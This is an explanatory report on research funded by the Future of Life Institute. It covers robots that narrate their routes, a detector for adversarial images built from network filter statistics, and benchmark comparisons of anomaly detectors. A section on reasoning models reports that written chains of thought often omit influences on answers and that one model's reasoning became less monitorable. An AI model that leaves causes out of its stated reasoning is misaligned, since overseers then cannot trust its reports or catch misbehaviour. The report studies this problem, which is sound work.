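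A similar experiment could have tested the spoken accounts. One group could have heard the robot describe several trips while another saw only where it ended up, and both could then have tried to pick out the trip on which something went wrong. The lights also had an advantage over the accounts, since the red flash showed viewers why the robot had stopped, while a list of corridors gives no reasons.

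### What happened and why

Selvaraj's 2017 master's thesis under Veloso and Rosenthal, *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, distinguishes describing from explaining. A robot describes its route if it names the street it took, and explains the route if it adds that this street was the shortest way. By this standard, the 2016 system produced descriptions, although its developers often called them explanations.

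The reasons for a route were often available elsewhere in the robots' software. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which one robot is heading to an office when another finds a blocked corridor on the first robot's route. The second robot reports the obstruction, and the scheduling program sends the first one another way. As with the locked door in the earlier example, an account of the corridors the robot used would leave out the one that caused the detour. To include it, the developers would have had to pass the scheduler's information to the narrating program and write a template for it.

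That would have required extra programming, but it was not a difficult research problem. People had written the CoBots' planning software, and it compared routes by quantities such as distance and time. For a sentence like "I came this way because the other corridor was blocked", a program could have taken the reason directly from the step that ruled out the other corridor. This makes CoBot a favourable case for explanation. Fixed rules connected the route to the words, so the 2016 program could describe a route faithfully without interpreting a learned network.

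The descriptions were still only as accurate as the data behind them. A CoBot estimates its position by comparing what its sensors detect with a map of the walls, and it sometimes gets lost. Even with the group's improved positioning method, an operator had to step in once every 8.13 kilometres on average. None of the published templates covers such an intervention. A developer looking for faults would need the sensor logs as well as the robot's account, especially since a wrong position would produce a fluent but wrong sentence.

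Selvaraj then took on a harder task, explaining a decision by a deep network. The labelled map had taken a lot of manual work, and repeating that work for every new building would have been impractical, so he looked for ways to label the robot's data automatically. He trained a network to recognise from a camera image which floor a CoBot had reached by elevator. The network made no mistakes on his test images.

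To explain one of these classifications, Selvaraj first used existing techniques to find the parts of the image that had influenced the network most. A second network then identified the objects in those parts, and the program put their names into a sentence. Here the words no longer follow from a record by fixed rules. The explanation could be wrong if the highlighting technique picked out the wrong region or the second network misidentified an object. Even if both are right, naming an object does not establish which of its properties, such as colour, shape or position, the first network used. Selvaraj recognised part of this difficulty and developed measures for comparing highlighting techniques. The thesis acknowledges no funder, so it is unclear whether FLI's grant contributed.

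### Other robots

In a project funded by the European Union, Veloso and Perera also helped adapt the method to ARMAR-III, a humanoid kitchen robot in Karlsruhe. In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues had the robot log its movements and actions as it worked. A user could ask about a particular time or object and choose an account of either whole actions or individual movements. The accounts of whole actions read naturally, as in "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand," while the accounts of movements give the distance the hand travelled in millimetres to six decimal places.

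This system relied on a real log, but a log can contain mistaken inferences. The software recorded a grasp whenever the robot's finger joints closed by more than a certain amount. If the hand had closed on empty air, the robot might later have reported grasping the cereal. Zhu and colleagues could not have discovered this in their evaluation, because they ran it in a simulator to avoid failures of perception and movement. Yet they had introduced the system as a way for people to find out what happened when a robot made a mistake. They also did not test it on listeners.

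Real sensor data are much harder to describe than a planned route. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) lists three obstacles: the data come in different forms, such as images, sound and depth measurements; the sensors record at different rates; and there is too much data to process easily while the robot is working. More recent systems often use a large language model to write the descriptions. In *From Woofs to Words* (2026), a robotic guide dog takes a blind person's spoken requests through a headset. The software turns each request into a formal task for a planner, and a language model then puts the plan into words. The system also describes the surroundings as they walk.

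Here, as with CoBot, an identifiable plan exists before anyone describes it. But CoBot's templates could insert only what the route and the map contained, while a language model can omit a step or add a plausible detail that isn't in the plan. A developer would have to compare the model's sentences with the plan to know whether they were faithful.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many of today's AI agents have no separate plan to compare with their descriptions. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. This text often reads like an explanation of why the model gave that answer, which CoBot's descriptions lacked. But the same learned network produces both the explanation and the answer, and no fixed rule guarantees that the explanation includes everything that influenced the answer.

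In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. These models are now old, and a hint in a test question is a simple kind of influence, but the result shows that a detailed and sensible chain of thought can leave out a cause.

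In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading the reasoning. Overseers can still learn a good deal from written reasoning, particularly when it mentions something they would want to stop. They can conclude much less from reasoning that looks harmless, and even less if the model has learned to leave certain considerations out.

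Such an account is also harder to check than CoBot's. A developer who doubted that a CoBot had passed the kitchen could look up the route and the label on the map. With a reasoning model, she has to change the input and see whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did, or examine the computations inside the network.

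## Laboratory experiments on detecting when a deep network is wrong

Fuxin Li's project examined the computations inside a network to get a warning that it might be wrong, rather than an explanation. Its main product was a detector for adversarial examples that he built with Xin Li. They released the paper in December 2016 and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2017. They acknowledge only FLI as a funder and cite two of its grant numbers. These are probably two instalments of the same award, because FLI paid most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

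### Refusing to extrapolate

When an input lies far from its training examples, a network has to extrapolate, and there is little reason to expect a correct answer. Many researchers responded to adversarial examples by adding them to the training data and retraining the network. Li and Li objected that one could almost always find new adversarial examples for the retrained network, because the space outside the training data is so much larger than the space inside it. Their slides from January 2017, *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*, proposed a more conservative rule: "Never do extrapolation!" Under this rule, the system should detect when an input lies outside the region covered by its training data and give no answer.

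It is hard to say where that region ends. An image or a layer's output may consist of thousands of numbers, and in a space with so many dimensions, even a huge collection of photographs is thinly spread. Almost every new image is far from all the others, so a simple distance measure would count nearly everything as extrapolation. The researchers therefore used the network's own filters, which condense an image into patterns that matter for recognition, and computed a few simple statistics from their outputs. Most earlier detectors used only the network's final output.

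### How adversarial images differ from ordinary ones

The team made most of its adversarial images with an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. Starting from a photograph *x*₀, the algorithm searches for a small change *r* that minimises

*c*‖*r*‖₁ + *L*(*f*(*x*₀ + *r*), *y*).

Here ‖*r*‖₁ is the total size of the changes to the pixels, and *L* measures how far the network *f* is from choosing the wrong category *y* that the attacker wants. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two. In the paper's illustration, a network classifies a photograph as a giant panda with 99 per cent confidence. After one barely visible change, it classifies the picture as a goldfish with 95 per cent confidence, and after another, as a shark with 94 per cent.

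Li and Li then compared 4,000 such images with 50,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used principal component analysis to study the activations in a late layer of VGG-16, a standard image network. This technique finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The adversarial images looked normal in the first two directions, but they varied less than ordinary images over the first 500 to 700 directions and more over the last 1,000 to 1,500. Some lay five or ten standard deviations from the average, which would be extremely rare for an ordinary photograph.

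The network's raw scores also differed between ordinary and adversarial images. An ordinary photograph had, on average, about one category with a raw score above 20, while only about one adversarial image in a hundred had any. The network still reported over 90 per cent confidence in the adversarial images, because the scores of the rival categories had fallen even further. The usual confidence figure, which is calculated from the raw scores, therefore hid this difference.

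A detector that used only the least important directions separated the two groups with 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers sensibly abandoned it because those directions have almost no effect on the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the detector could erase the traces there and still fool the network. The detector they kept must also withstand an attacker who knows about it.

### From one image to a verdict

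Differences in spread and in extreme values show up in a large sample of images, but a detector has to judge one image at a time. The researchers therefore treated each image as a large sample of pixels. A convolutional layer with *K* filters produces *K* numbers at each position in its output. If the output measures 50 by 50, one image provides 2,500 positions, enough to calculate meaningful statistics.

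For each layer, the program calculates:

- the average size of the normalised principal-component coefficients, explained below;
- the minimum and maximum output of each filter;
- the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each filter's output.

To obtain the coefficients, the program first finds the principal directions of the layer's output on ordinary images, and the standard deviation *s*ₖ along each direction *k*. For a new image with *n* positions, it measures the coordinate *z*ᵢₖ of every position *i* along that direction and calculates

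*x*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*z*ᵢₖ| / *s*ₖ.

Suppose *s*ₖ is 2 and a tiny output has four positions with coordinates 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. Then *x*ₖ is 0.375. It would be about 0.8 if the coordinates followed a bell curve with the usual spread, so this image varies unusually little in that direction. Altogether, the program keeps six numbers per filter, or 384 for a layer with 64 filters, regardless of image size.

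A support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two groups, then uses these numbers to classify the image as ordinary or adversarial. Each layer has its own classifier, and the classifiers run in a cascade, an arrangement borrowed from face detection. The first classifier uses the first layer's statistics. If it classifies the image as ordinary, the process stops. Otherwise the image goes to the second classifier, which uses the statistics of both layers, and so on. The detector flags the image only if every classifier labels it adversarial.

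This saves work, because most ordinary images are easy to clear. In early experiments with VGG-16, the first layer alone cleared more than 80 per cent of them without clearing any adversarial images. During training, each later classifier sees only the ordinary images that the earlier ones failed to clear, so it specialises in the difficult cases.

The cascade gives up some detections in exchange for far fewer false alarms, because its overall detection rate and false alarm rate are each the product of the rates at every stage. Li and Li set each stage to pass on 97 per cent of the adversarial images for AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, so five stages retain about 86 per cent. If each stage also passed on half of the ordinary images that reached it, only about 3 per cent would get through all five.

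The researchers expected the design to resist attack. Most attacks follow a gradient, which indicates how the result would change if each pixel changed slightly, and they argued that their statistics had no usable gradient. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a maximum still rises and falls with the largest value, and an attacker can use that change as a guide. They also expected several classifiers to be harder to deceive than one. But they did not test the detector on images designed to evade it, and left "multiple rounds of adversarial detection and counter-detection" to future work.

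### Results and conflicting figures

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the detector on 2,000 L-BFGS adversarial images and 45,000 ordinary ones. They tested it on another 2,000 adversarial images and 5,000 ordinary ones, and averaged the accuracy over 20 random trials. The training set did not include the original photographs used to make the adversarial test images, so the detector could not succeed by remembering them.

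They also tested it on 5,000 "evolved" images, which a different algorithm produces by imitating natural selection. People see abstract patterns in them, but AlexNet assigns them to ordinary categories with high confidence. The images did not fool VGG-16, so this test used only AlexNet. In a supplement to the paper, Li and Li added a test on ResNet-50, a newer network, with adversarial images from the DeepFool method.

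| Network | Adversarial images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | 83.4% | 0.907 |
| VGG-16 | L-BFGS | 90.7% | 0.935 |
| AlexNet | Evolved | 97.3% | 0.982 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | not given | over 0.90 |

The AUC for VGG-16 comes from the Li and Li slides because the text of the published paper gives only the accuracy. The other figures in the slides match the paper, except for one accuracy that differs by 0.1 percentage points.

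The Future of Life Institute published different numbers. The first-year progress report reproduced by Kumar gives an AUC of over 0.96 and says the detector catches 90 per cent of adversarial images at a false alarm rate below 10 per cent. The institute's article of February 2017 repeats the 96 per cent figure as accuracy, which is a different measure. Neither text identifies the network or the type of image. No published L-BFGS result reaches an AUC of 0.96, so the figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment or from the evolved images. The detection and false alarm rates fit the VGG-16 result well, because a detector that correctly classifies 90 per cent of adversarial images and 90 per cent of normal ones has an accuracy of 90 per cent, whatever the proportion of each. The table is the better source because each of its figures belongs to a known experiment.

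The cascade was better than any single layer, the best of which reached 79 per cent accuracy on AlexNet and 84 per cent on VGG-16. On AlexNet, its AUC was also more than 9 percentage points higher than that of OpenMax, a recent method that adjusted a network's final scores to let it reject inputs. The early layers carried much of the useful information. On ResNet-50, the first three stages found nearly all the adversarial images, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that statistics from several initial layers are enough for good accuracy.

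The evolved images are the best evidence that the detector had learned something general, because it had seen none of them in training. But they were also an easy test. The researchers noted that these images look very unnatural and differ statistically from photographs much more than L-BFGS images do. The DeepFool result is weaker evidence, because the team trained that version of the detector on DeepFool images. It shows that the method works on another network and another attack, but not that a detector trained on one subtle attack will recognise another.

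Li objected to retraining because there are too many possible adversarial images to collect. The same objection applies to training a detector, since 2,000 images from one algorithm cannot represent them all. Later, stronger tests found detectors from this period much less reliable than their designers had reported, so the figures in the table are best treated as upper limits.

### Repairing the image

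The differences in the first layer led Li and Li to try a simple repair. They replaced each pixel of a detected L-BFGS image with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it and ran the network again. They counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's top five. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 73.0 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for the original photographs. A 5-by-5 average reached only 68.0 per cent, presumably because it blurred the picture more. An existing method that crops the image around the main object reached 82.6 per cent but is more complicated.

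Averaging works because the attack raises some pixels and lowers their neighbours, and these small changes largely cancel out while the shape of a panda remains. The researchers concluded that the networks of the time depended too much on tiny local patterns that a person would ignore, and they recommended designs that take in a larger part of the image at once. This is the closest the study came to explaining an error, and the explanation is for people who design networks. The researchers had no similar explanation for individual images. When they looked through the images that the detector had judged rightly and wrongly, they saw no pattern.

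### When to decline

Li's proposal was about whether to trust a prediction, and the supplement contains one experiment on that decision. Let *t* be the estimated probability that an image is adversarial, and *w* the probability that the network is wrong if the image is ordinary. Answering an adversarial image has a cost *e*_q, and declining to answer has a cost *e*_a. The system should answer only if

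(1 − *t*) × *w* + *t* × *e*_q < *e*_a.

The detector gives *t*, and the network's softmax confidence gives an estimate of *w*. Li and Li set *e*_q to 10 and tried values of *e*_a between 2 and 8. If *t* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.2, the expected loss from answering is 0.12 + 4 = 4.12, so the system should decline if the loss from declining is 2 but answer if it is 8.

They tested the rule on 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 DeepFool images. When ResNet-50 had to answer for every image, it was right a little under half the time. When the penalty for declining was low, the system refused all the adversarial images but also many ordinary ones. When the penalty was high, it answered some adversarial ones. Accuracy on the ordinary images it answered also improved as it declined more often, because the refused images included some on which the network was unsure.

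However, the chosen values gave ordinary mistakes little weight. Since *w* cannot exceed 1 and *e*_a was at least 2, the rule as written would never make the system decline an image that was certainly ordinary, even if the network was certain to be wrong about it. Doubt about the answer could change the decision only when there was already some suspicion of tampering.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

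Half of the images in that experiment were adversarial, a far higher proportion than in most real settings. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is corrupted and that the detector performs as in the progress report, with 90 per cent detection and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. For every 1,000 images, it would raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. A robot that checked ten images a second would have a false alarm about once a second, which is too often to stop for each one.

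The rule for declining leads to the same conclusion. In the half-and-half test, an alarm from a detector with these rates would raise *t* to 0.9. The expected penalty for answering would then be at least 9, so the system should decline at any of the penalties the researchers tried. If only 1 image in 1,000 is corrupted, the same alarm raises *t* to 0.009. The expected penalty for answering is then at most about 1.1, so the system should answer despite the alarm.

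For even half of its alarms to be correct at this base rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent while catching 90 per cent of the corrupted images. It may have come close on the evolved images, for which the researchers report more than 96 per cent accuracy and no false alarms. But 5,000 ordinary test images are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.06 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms among them. The detector fell far short of this standard on the subtler L-BFGS images.

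False alarms matter less if the response to them takes little effort and causes little disruption. A system could average the pixels of every suspicious image and classify it again, or take a second photograph from another angle. Alarms that make a car brake or require a person to check the screen need to be correct much more often.

### Tampered images and wrong answers

Li's grant was to study when a deep network is going to be wrong, but the main experiments tested whether a detector could tell that somebody had tampered with an image. The two problems overlap because the adversarial images in the study were built to produce wrong answers, but networks also make many mistakes on ordinary photographs. The Li and Li slides give error rates in the ImageNet competition of 7 per cent for VGG and 16 per cent for AlexNet. Among 1,000 images of which one is adversarial, VGG would therefore get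 about 70 ordinary images wrong. The detector's training labels count ordinary images as normal even when the network misclassifies them, so a perfect detector would find the tampered image and miss the other mistakes.

The tests also did not include the accidents that Li described to FLI. He said that a robot has to notice unknown objects, such as a deer that jumps into the road, and that his team was trying "to bridge the gap". He added that the flat stock photographs used in training look very different from what a robot sees as it moves about. Yet every normal image in the experiments came from one such collection, and an algorithm produced every abnormal one. Recognising natural photographs of unfamiliar things is a separate problem, which other researchers studied directly. The paper does not include the experiment that the team had planned on the Tesla crash, and it leaves realistic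 applications to future work.

The method also differed from the proposal. Li's proposed distance measure would, in principle, have needed only examples of normal images. The finished detector learned a boundary between normal images and one kind of attack, which is easier but depends on the attack chosen. It kept the idea of using a simple classifier to look for problems in a network's intermediate activations. Researchers later used this approach, under the name of probes, to find out what information a network represents.

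### Why training succeeds

The grant's other aim was to explain why training deep networks succeeds. According to the abstract held by the Future of Life Institute, Li planned to study mini-batches, the small groups of examples a training algorithm uses for each adjustment of the weights, and to compare the effects of different batch sizes. He hoped this would lead to training procedures that need less human tuning. But the first-year report in Kumar describes work "mainly" on the confidence estimate, and neither that report nor the second-year plans include any study of mini-batches.

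The nearest published work is *Filter Shaping for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017), which credits the National Science Foundation and not FLI. It examines why small square filters suit photographs. The team proved a bound on the complexity of a simple convolutional network, a quantity that indicates how easily the network might fit accidental patterns in its training data. The bound is lower when each filter covers positions whose values tend to be similar. In 1,000 photographs, each pixel was most strongly correlated with its immediate neighbours, so a small square is a good choice.

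Sound recordings and genes have different patterns, so the researchers let the data determine the filter's shape. On pictures of the frequencies in birdsong, the customised filters were about 5 per cent more accurate than 3-by-3 squares. They also worked with a wider range of learning rates, which developers usually have to tune by hand. Li and colleagues thus made some progress on the problem of manual tuning that Li had raised in his FLI proposal. Their theory explains a choice of network design, but not how the training algorithm finds good weights.

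Li has continued to work on methods for estimating when to trust a network. In 2026, he lists them among his research topics on his group's page, along with methods for explaining how image networks reach their decisions.

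## Benchmark comparisons of anomaly detectors

Li and Li's detector learned from examples of the attack it had to catch. Dietterich's team at Oregon State wanted anomaly scores that need no such examples, because nobody can list unknown unknowns in advance. The team had to choose one of the many existing algorithms of this kind to build on, but the published comparisons were little help. Dietterich, Fern and colleagues complained in *Anomaly Detection* (2016), the slides for a workshop talk that June, that most researchers tested their algorithms on only a few datasets, which were often proprietary or very easy. The group therefore built a large public collection of test problems.

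The work began before the FLI grant. In *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2013) compared six algorithms on 4,369 test problems, or benchmarks. The US Army Research Office and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded that study. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) released a longer paper under the same title, with 24,800 benchmarks.

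During the first year of the grant, the team decided to start the study again. According to the progress report in Kumar, journal reviewers had criticised a draft, and the researchers were also dissatisfied with parts of their analysis. The grant paid for part of the new work, although the team had not planned it when they applied to FLI. The rebuilt study of August 2016, renamed *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, compares eight algorithms on 25,685 benchmarks, a total of 205,480 tests.

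### Making anomalies from ordinary data

Most detectors look for outliers, points that differ from the rest of the data. But their users want to find anomalies, points that a different process produced, such as fraudulent payments among honest ones. An honest payment can be an outlier, and careful fraudsters try to make their payments look ordinary. To measure how well a detector finds anomalies, researchers need data in which they know which process produced each point. Artificial data would meet this need but lack the irregularities of real measurements.

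The Oregon State group instead adapted 19 labelled datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They took every dataset with numerical values, at least 1,000 cases and no more than 200 features, except time series. The datasets cover subjects such as wine, shellfish, handwritten digits and telescope signals. The team added one artificial dataset as a control in the rebuild.

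They then divided each dataset into normal points and candidate anomalies. If the data had two classes, the smaller one supplied the anomalies. If there were more, the researchers trained a classifier to tell them apart and put the classes it confused most on opposite sides, to make the problem hard. If a dataset had a numerical quantity to predict instead of classes, they split it at the median.

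From each divided dataset, they drew many smaller ones while varying four properties:

| Property | Measure | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Point difficulty | Average probability that a classifier trained on the labels gives to the wrong group | Four bands between 0 and 1 |
| Relative frequency | Share of points that are anomalies | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Clusteredness | log(variance of normal points / variance of anomalies) | Below 0 (scattered), above 0 (clustered) |
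| Irrelevant features | Growth in the average distance between points after adding noise | 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times |

Each property also had a control setting, in which the researchers did not adjust it. They tried to make five benchmarks for every combination of settings, each with at most 6,000 points, but some datasets had too few suitable points.

The program created each irrelevant feature by copying values at random from one of the original columns. A column of randomly reassigned acidity readings, for example, has realistic values but carries no information about which wines are anomalies. Distances between random points grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling the average distance takes about four times as many features. A dataset with 10 useful features would therefore need about 30 irrelevant ones added.

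### The detectors

The eight algorithms in the rebuilt study belong to four families. Density methods estimate how common points are in each region and give high anomaly scores to points in sparse regions. Robust kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up, while limiting the influence of outliers. The ensemble Gaussian mixture model fits between one and six larger bell curves, repeats this on many random resamples of the data, and averages the results.

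One-class methods draw a boundary around most of the data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) maps the data into a new space and separates most of the points from the origin. Support vector data description encloses most of the points in the smallest sphere it can. In both methods, points beyond the boundary get the highest anomaly scores.

Neighbour methods score each point by its position relative to its neighbours. The local outlier factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours, so it can detect a point that is isolated by local standards. Angle-based detection measures the angles between pairs of neighbours as seen from the point. These angles vary little for a point far outside the data, because its neighbours all lie in much the same direction.

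The last family uses random cuts or projections of the data. LODA ("lightweight online detector of anomalies") projects the data onto many random lines and records how common each position on each line is. The other member is Isolation Forest, which F. T. Liu, K. M. Ting and Z.-H. Zhou introduced in 2008.

### How Isolation Forest works

Isolation Forest finds anomalies by splitting data at random, because random splits usually isolate an unusual point sooner than an ordinary one. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of the data and picks a feature at random. It then picks a random threshold between that feature's lowest and highest values and splits the sample in two. It keeps splitting each part the same way until it has isolated the points.

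Suppose a sample has a single feature with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first threshold can fall anywhere between 1 and 20. It has a 16/19 (84 per cent) chance of falling above 4 and isolating the 20, but a 1/19 chance of isolating the 1. No single threshold can isolate the 3, because it has neighbours on both sides.

The number of cuts needed to isolate a point *x* is its depth, *h*(*x*). One tree is too random to be reliable, so the program builds many, typically 100, and calculates the average depth E[*h*(*x*)]. The anomaly score is

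*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*n*)),

where *n* is the number of points in each tree's sample and *c*(*n*) is the depth to expect of an average point:

*c*(*n*) = 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*.

For a sample of 256, the size that Liu and his co-authors recommended, *c* is about 10.25. A point with an average depth of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.25), or about 0.76, and one with an average depth of 10.25 scores 0.5. The score approaches 1 for points that almost any cut would isolate.

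The formula puts the scores on a common scale but does not change the order of the points, because a smaller average depth always gives a higher score. The AUC depends only on that order, so the benchmark results would have been the same if the researchers had ranked the points by average depth instead.

The method is known to be weaker when several anomalies lie close together, because the program needs additional cuts to separate them from one another, which increases their depth and lowers their scores. Its inventors later proposed a version with slanted cuts to deal with such clusters, but in the 2015 study that version performed much worse than the original. Under the FLI grant, Dietterich's team tried rotating the data at random before cutting them, which helped when features were strongly correlated.

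### Excluding hopeless benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks were so hard that no algorithm could be expected to solve them. The rebuilt study therefore compared every result with random guessing. The researchers generated a million random rankings for each combination of normal points and anomalies, and required a detector to beat 99.9 per cent of them. They discarded benchmarks on which all eight detectors failed this test.

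They applied the test to the AUC and to average precision, which places more weight on the top of the ranking. To calculate average precision, one goes down the list from the highest score, notes at each anomaly the share of points so far that are anomalies, and averages these shares. If a benchmark's two anomalies come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The researchers divided average precision by the value random guessing would give and called the result "lift".

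All eight detectors failed on 41 per cent of the benchmarks by AUC and on 51 per cent by average precision. The failure rate varied widely with the source dataset. By AUC, it was 97 per cent on benchmarks made from a dataset about yeast proteins and 5 per cent on those made from a dataset about the layout of printed pages.

Benchmarks with the fewest anomalies also failed often, 73 per cent of the time by AUC. With a limit of 6,000 points, a benchmark in which 0.1 per cent are anomalies contains at most six. A detector would need an AUC of about 0.84 to beat 99.9 per cent of random rankings of six anomalies, but only about 0.54 if there were 600. A detector could therefore be useful on a benchmark with rare anomalies and still fail the test. The filter also depends on the algorithms in the study, since a ninth algorithm might have succeeded on some of the discarded benchmarks.

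### Which detectors did best

Isolation Forest led in 2013, ranking among the top three of six algorithms on 17 of the 19 datasets. In the first version of the 2015 paper, the local outlier factor was slightly ahead of it. In the rebuilt study, Isolation Forest was first again, with an average performance equivalent to an AUC of 0.75 and a lift of about 3. Support vector data description came last, with an AUC of 0.54 and a lift of 1.3, and the one-class SVM also did badly. The other five algorithms had similar results.

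The overall ranking conceals large differences between kinds of problem. Emmott and colleagues averaged the AUCs after converting them to log-odds, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. Converted back, their averages for three groups of benchmarks are:

| Detector | No added irrelevant features | Many irrelevant features | Clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
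| Robust kernel density | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian mixture ensemble | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LODA | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One-class SVM | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Support vector data description | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Isolation Forest came fourth without irrelevant features, narrowly behind the two density methods and angle-based detection. It ranked first overall because irrelevant features harmed it less than they harmed the other methods. Whether it is the best choice for a new problem therefore depends partly on how many irrelevant features the data contain. But the 2013 benchmarks had no added irrelevant features, so its good result there must have had other causes.

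The poor results of the one-class methods may also have more than one cause. Both require the user to choose several settings, and the researchers concluded that the methods were difficult to set up correctly. That is a reason not to recommend them, but it does not prove that they are bad algorithms.

The leading results look more modest when compared with those of a very simple detector, which scores each point by its distance from the average of all the data. Isolation Forest's AUC was typically only about 11 per cent higher than the simple detector's, although its average precision was about 36 per cent higher. The one-class SVM's AUC was about 10 per cent lower. Emmott and colleagues suspected that most of the algorithms were measuring roughly the same thing, and warned that many impressive published results might come from problems that the simple detector could also solve.

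### The problem mattered more than the algorithm

To separate the effects of problem and algorithm, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted performance from the original dataset, the four controlled properties and the choice of detector. They then removed one factor at a time and recorded how much less of the variation the model explained:

| Factor removed | Loss for AUC (percentage points) | Loss for lift (percentage points) |
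|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 24 | 12 |
| All four controlled properties | 18 | 40 |
| Relative frequency only | 7 | 23 |
| Choice of algorithm | 5 | 4 |

The full model explained 50 per cent of the variation in AUC and 64 per cent of the variation in lift. By either measure, the problem mattered much more than the algorithm. Relative frequency had a large effect on lift, partly for arithmetic reasons. Random guessing gives an average precision close to the share of anomalies, so lift cannot go much above 10 when a tenth of the points are anomalies, but it can approach 1,000 when one in a thousand is.

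Emmott and colleagues used four of their own datasets to show that a researcher could make a particular detector look best by choosing which datasets to test it on. On these four, robust kernel density estimation had the best AUC and LODA had the best lift, so an advocate of either could have claimed it was the best detector by reporting only one measure.

The group nevertheless judged Isolation Forest fast and accurate enough to be the basis for the second year of the FLI project, and dropped a plan to refine a different kind of detector.

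### More data, worse results

To test whether detectors improve with more data, the team measured learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training points. According to the progress report in Kumar, the performance of several detectors rose quickly until they had seen about 500 to 2,000 points and then began to decline. The quick rise led the team to develop a mathematical theory of why so few examples can be enough. The decline surprised the researchers even more, and they were still studying it when they wrote the report.

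Clustering of anomalies may partly explain the decline. The training data mixed normal points with anomalies. If 1 per cent are anomalies, a sample of 256 contains two or three on average, while a sample of 10,000 contains about 100. A hundred anomalies from one source could form a dense group that a detector classifies as normal. This would fit the known weakness of Isolation Forest, but the progress report gives neither the cause nor the size of the decline.

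In the benchmark study, Isolation Forest worked best with 2,048 points per tree, eight times the number its inventors had recommended. The learning curves stopped rising at about that size. Designers of systems that collect data continuously should therefore test how much data to give the detector, and not assume that using all of it is safest.

### From constructed anomalies to real ones

The benchmarks can show how a detector responds when one property of a problem changes and the others stay the same. They are less informative about which detector will find a real fraud or a failing sensor. An unusual class of wine does come from a different process, but nobody tried to hide it among the others, as a fraudster would. The data also consisted of separate rows of numbers, whereas a robot's sensors produce a continuous stream.

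Real anomalies can also be much rarer. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates of one in 100,000 or one in a million for many security applications, at least a hundred times rarer than in their most extreme setting. False alarms would then be an even greater problem.

In 2013 Emmott and colleagues had proposed a way to check whether the benchmarks were realistic, but left it for future work. Researchers would measure the difficulty, frequency and clusteredness of a real problem, find the most similar benchmark, and see whether the same detector did best on both. The check would require real anomalies that were already labelled, because the difficulty and clusteredness measures both need labels, and the designer of a system that may face unknown unknowns does not have those labels.

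ADBench, which became the standard benchmark for tabular data after 2022, took 11 of its 57 datasets from the collection. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) criticise ADBench because most of its anomalies resemble large random noise in every feature, which simple distance-based detectors find easily. They also name a yeast dataset among those on which most detectors do little better than chance.

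Their replacement is much larger, with 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the anomalies are cases labeled in the original data as frauds, failures, defects or something similar. These are closer to what users want to find than an arbitrary class of wine is. Another 856 come from classification data, much as in the Oregon State method, and the other 800 are artificial.

Isolation Forest came twelfth of 14 methods in this comparison, with an average rank of 9.56 on a measure similar to average precision, behind the one-class SVM at 8.15. The overall leader, at 4.84, was OutFormer, a network that learns from many other datasets in advance and can then score a new one without further training. A Gaussian mixture ensemble had the best average rank of the older methods, 4.88, almost level with OutFormer, though OutFormer did better in a paired statistical test.

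The two studies set different tasks, so the new ranking does not simply overturn the old one. Ding and colleagues trained the detectors on normal points only, while the Oregon State group gave them a mixture that included the anomalies. Clean training data should especially help methods that model what is normal, such as one-class boundaries and density estimates. The Oregon State group also added irrelevant features, which favoured Isolation Forest. Without those features, Isolation Forest did slightly worse than the Gaussian mixture ensemble but still far better than the one-class SVM. The reversal between Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM therefore needs another explanation, such as the clean training data or the choice of settings.

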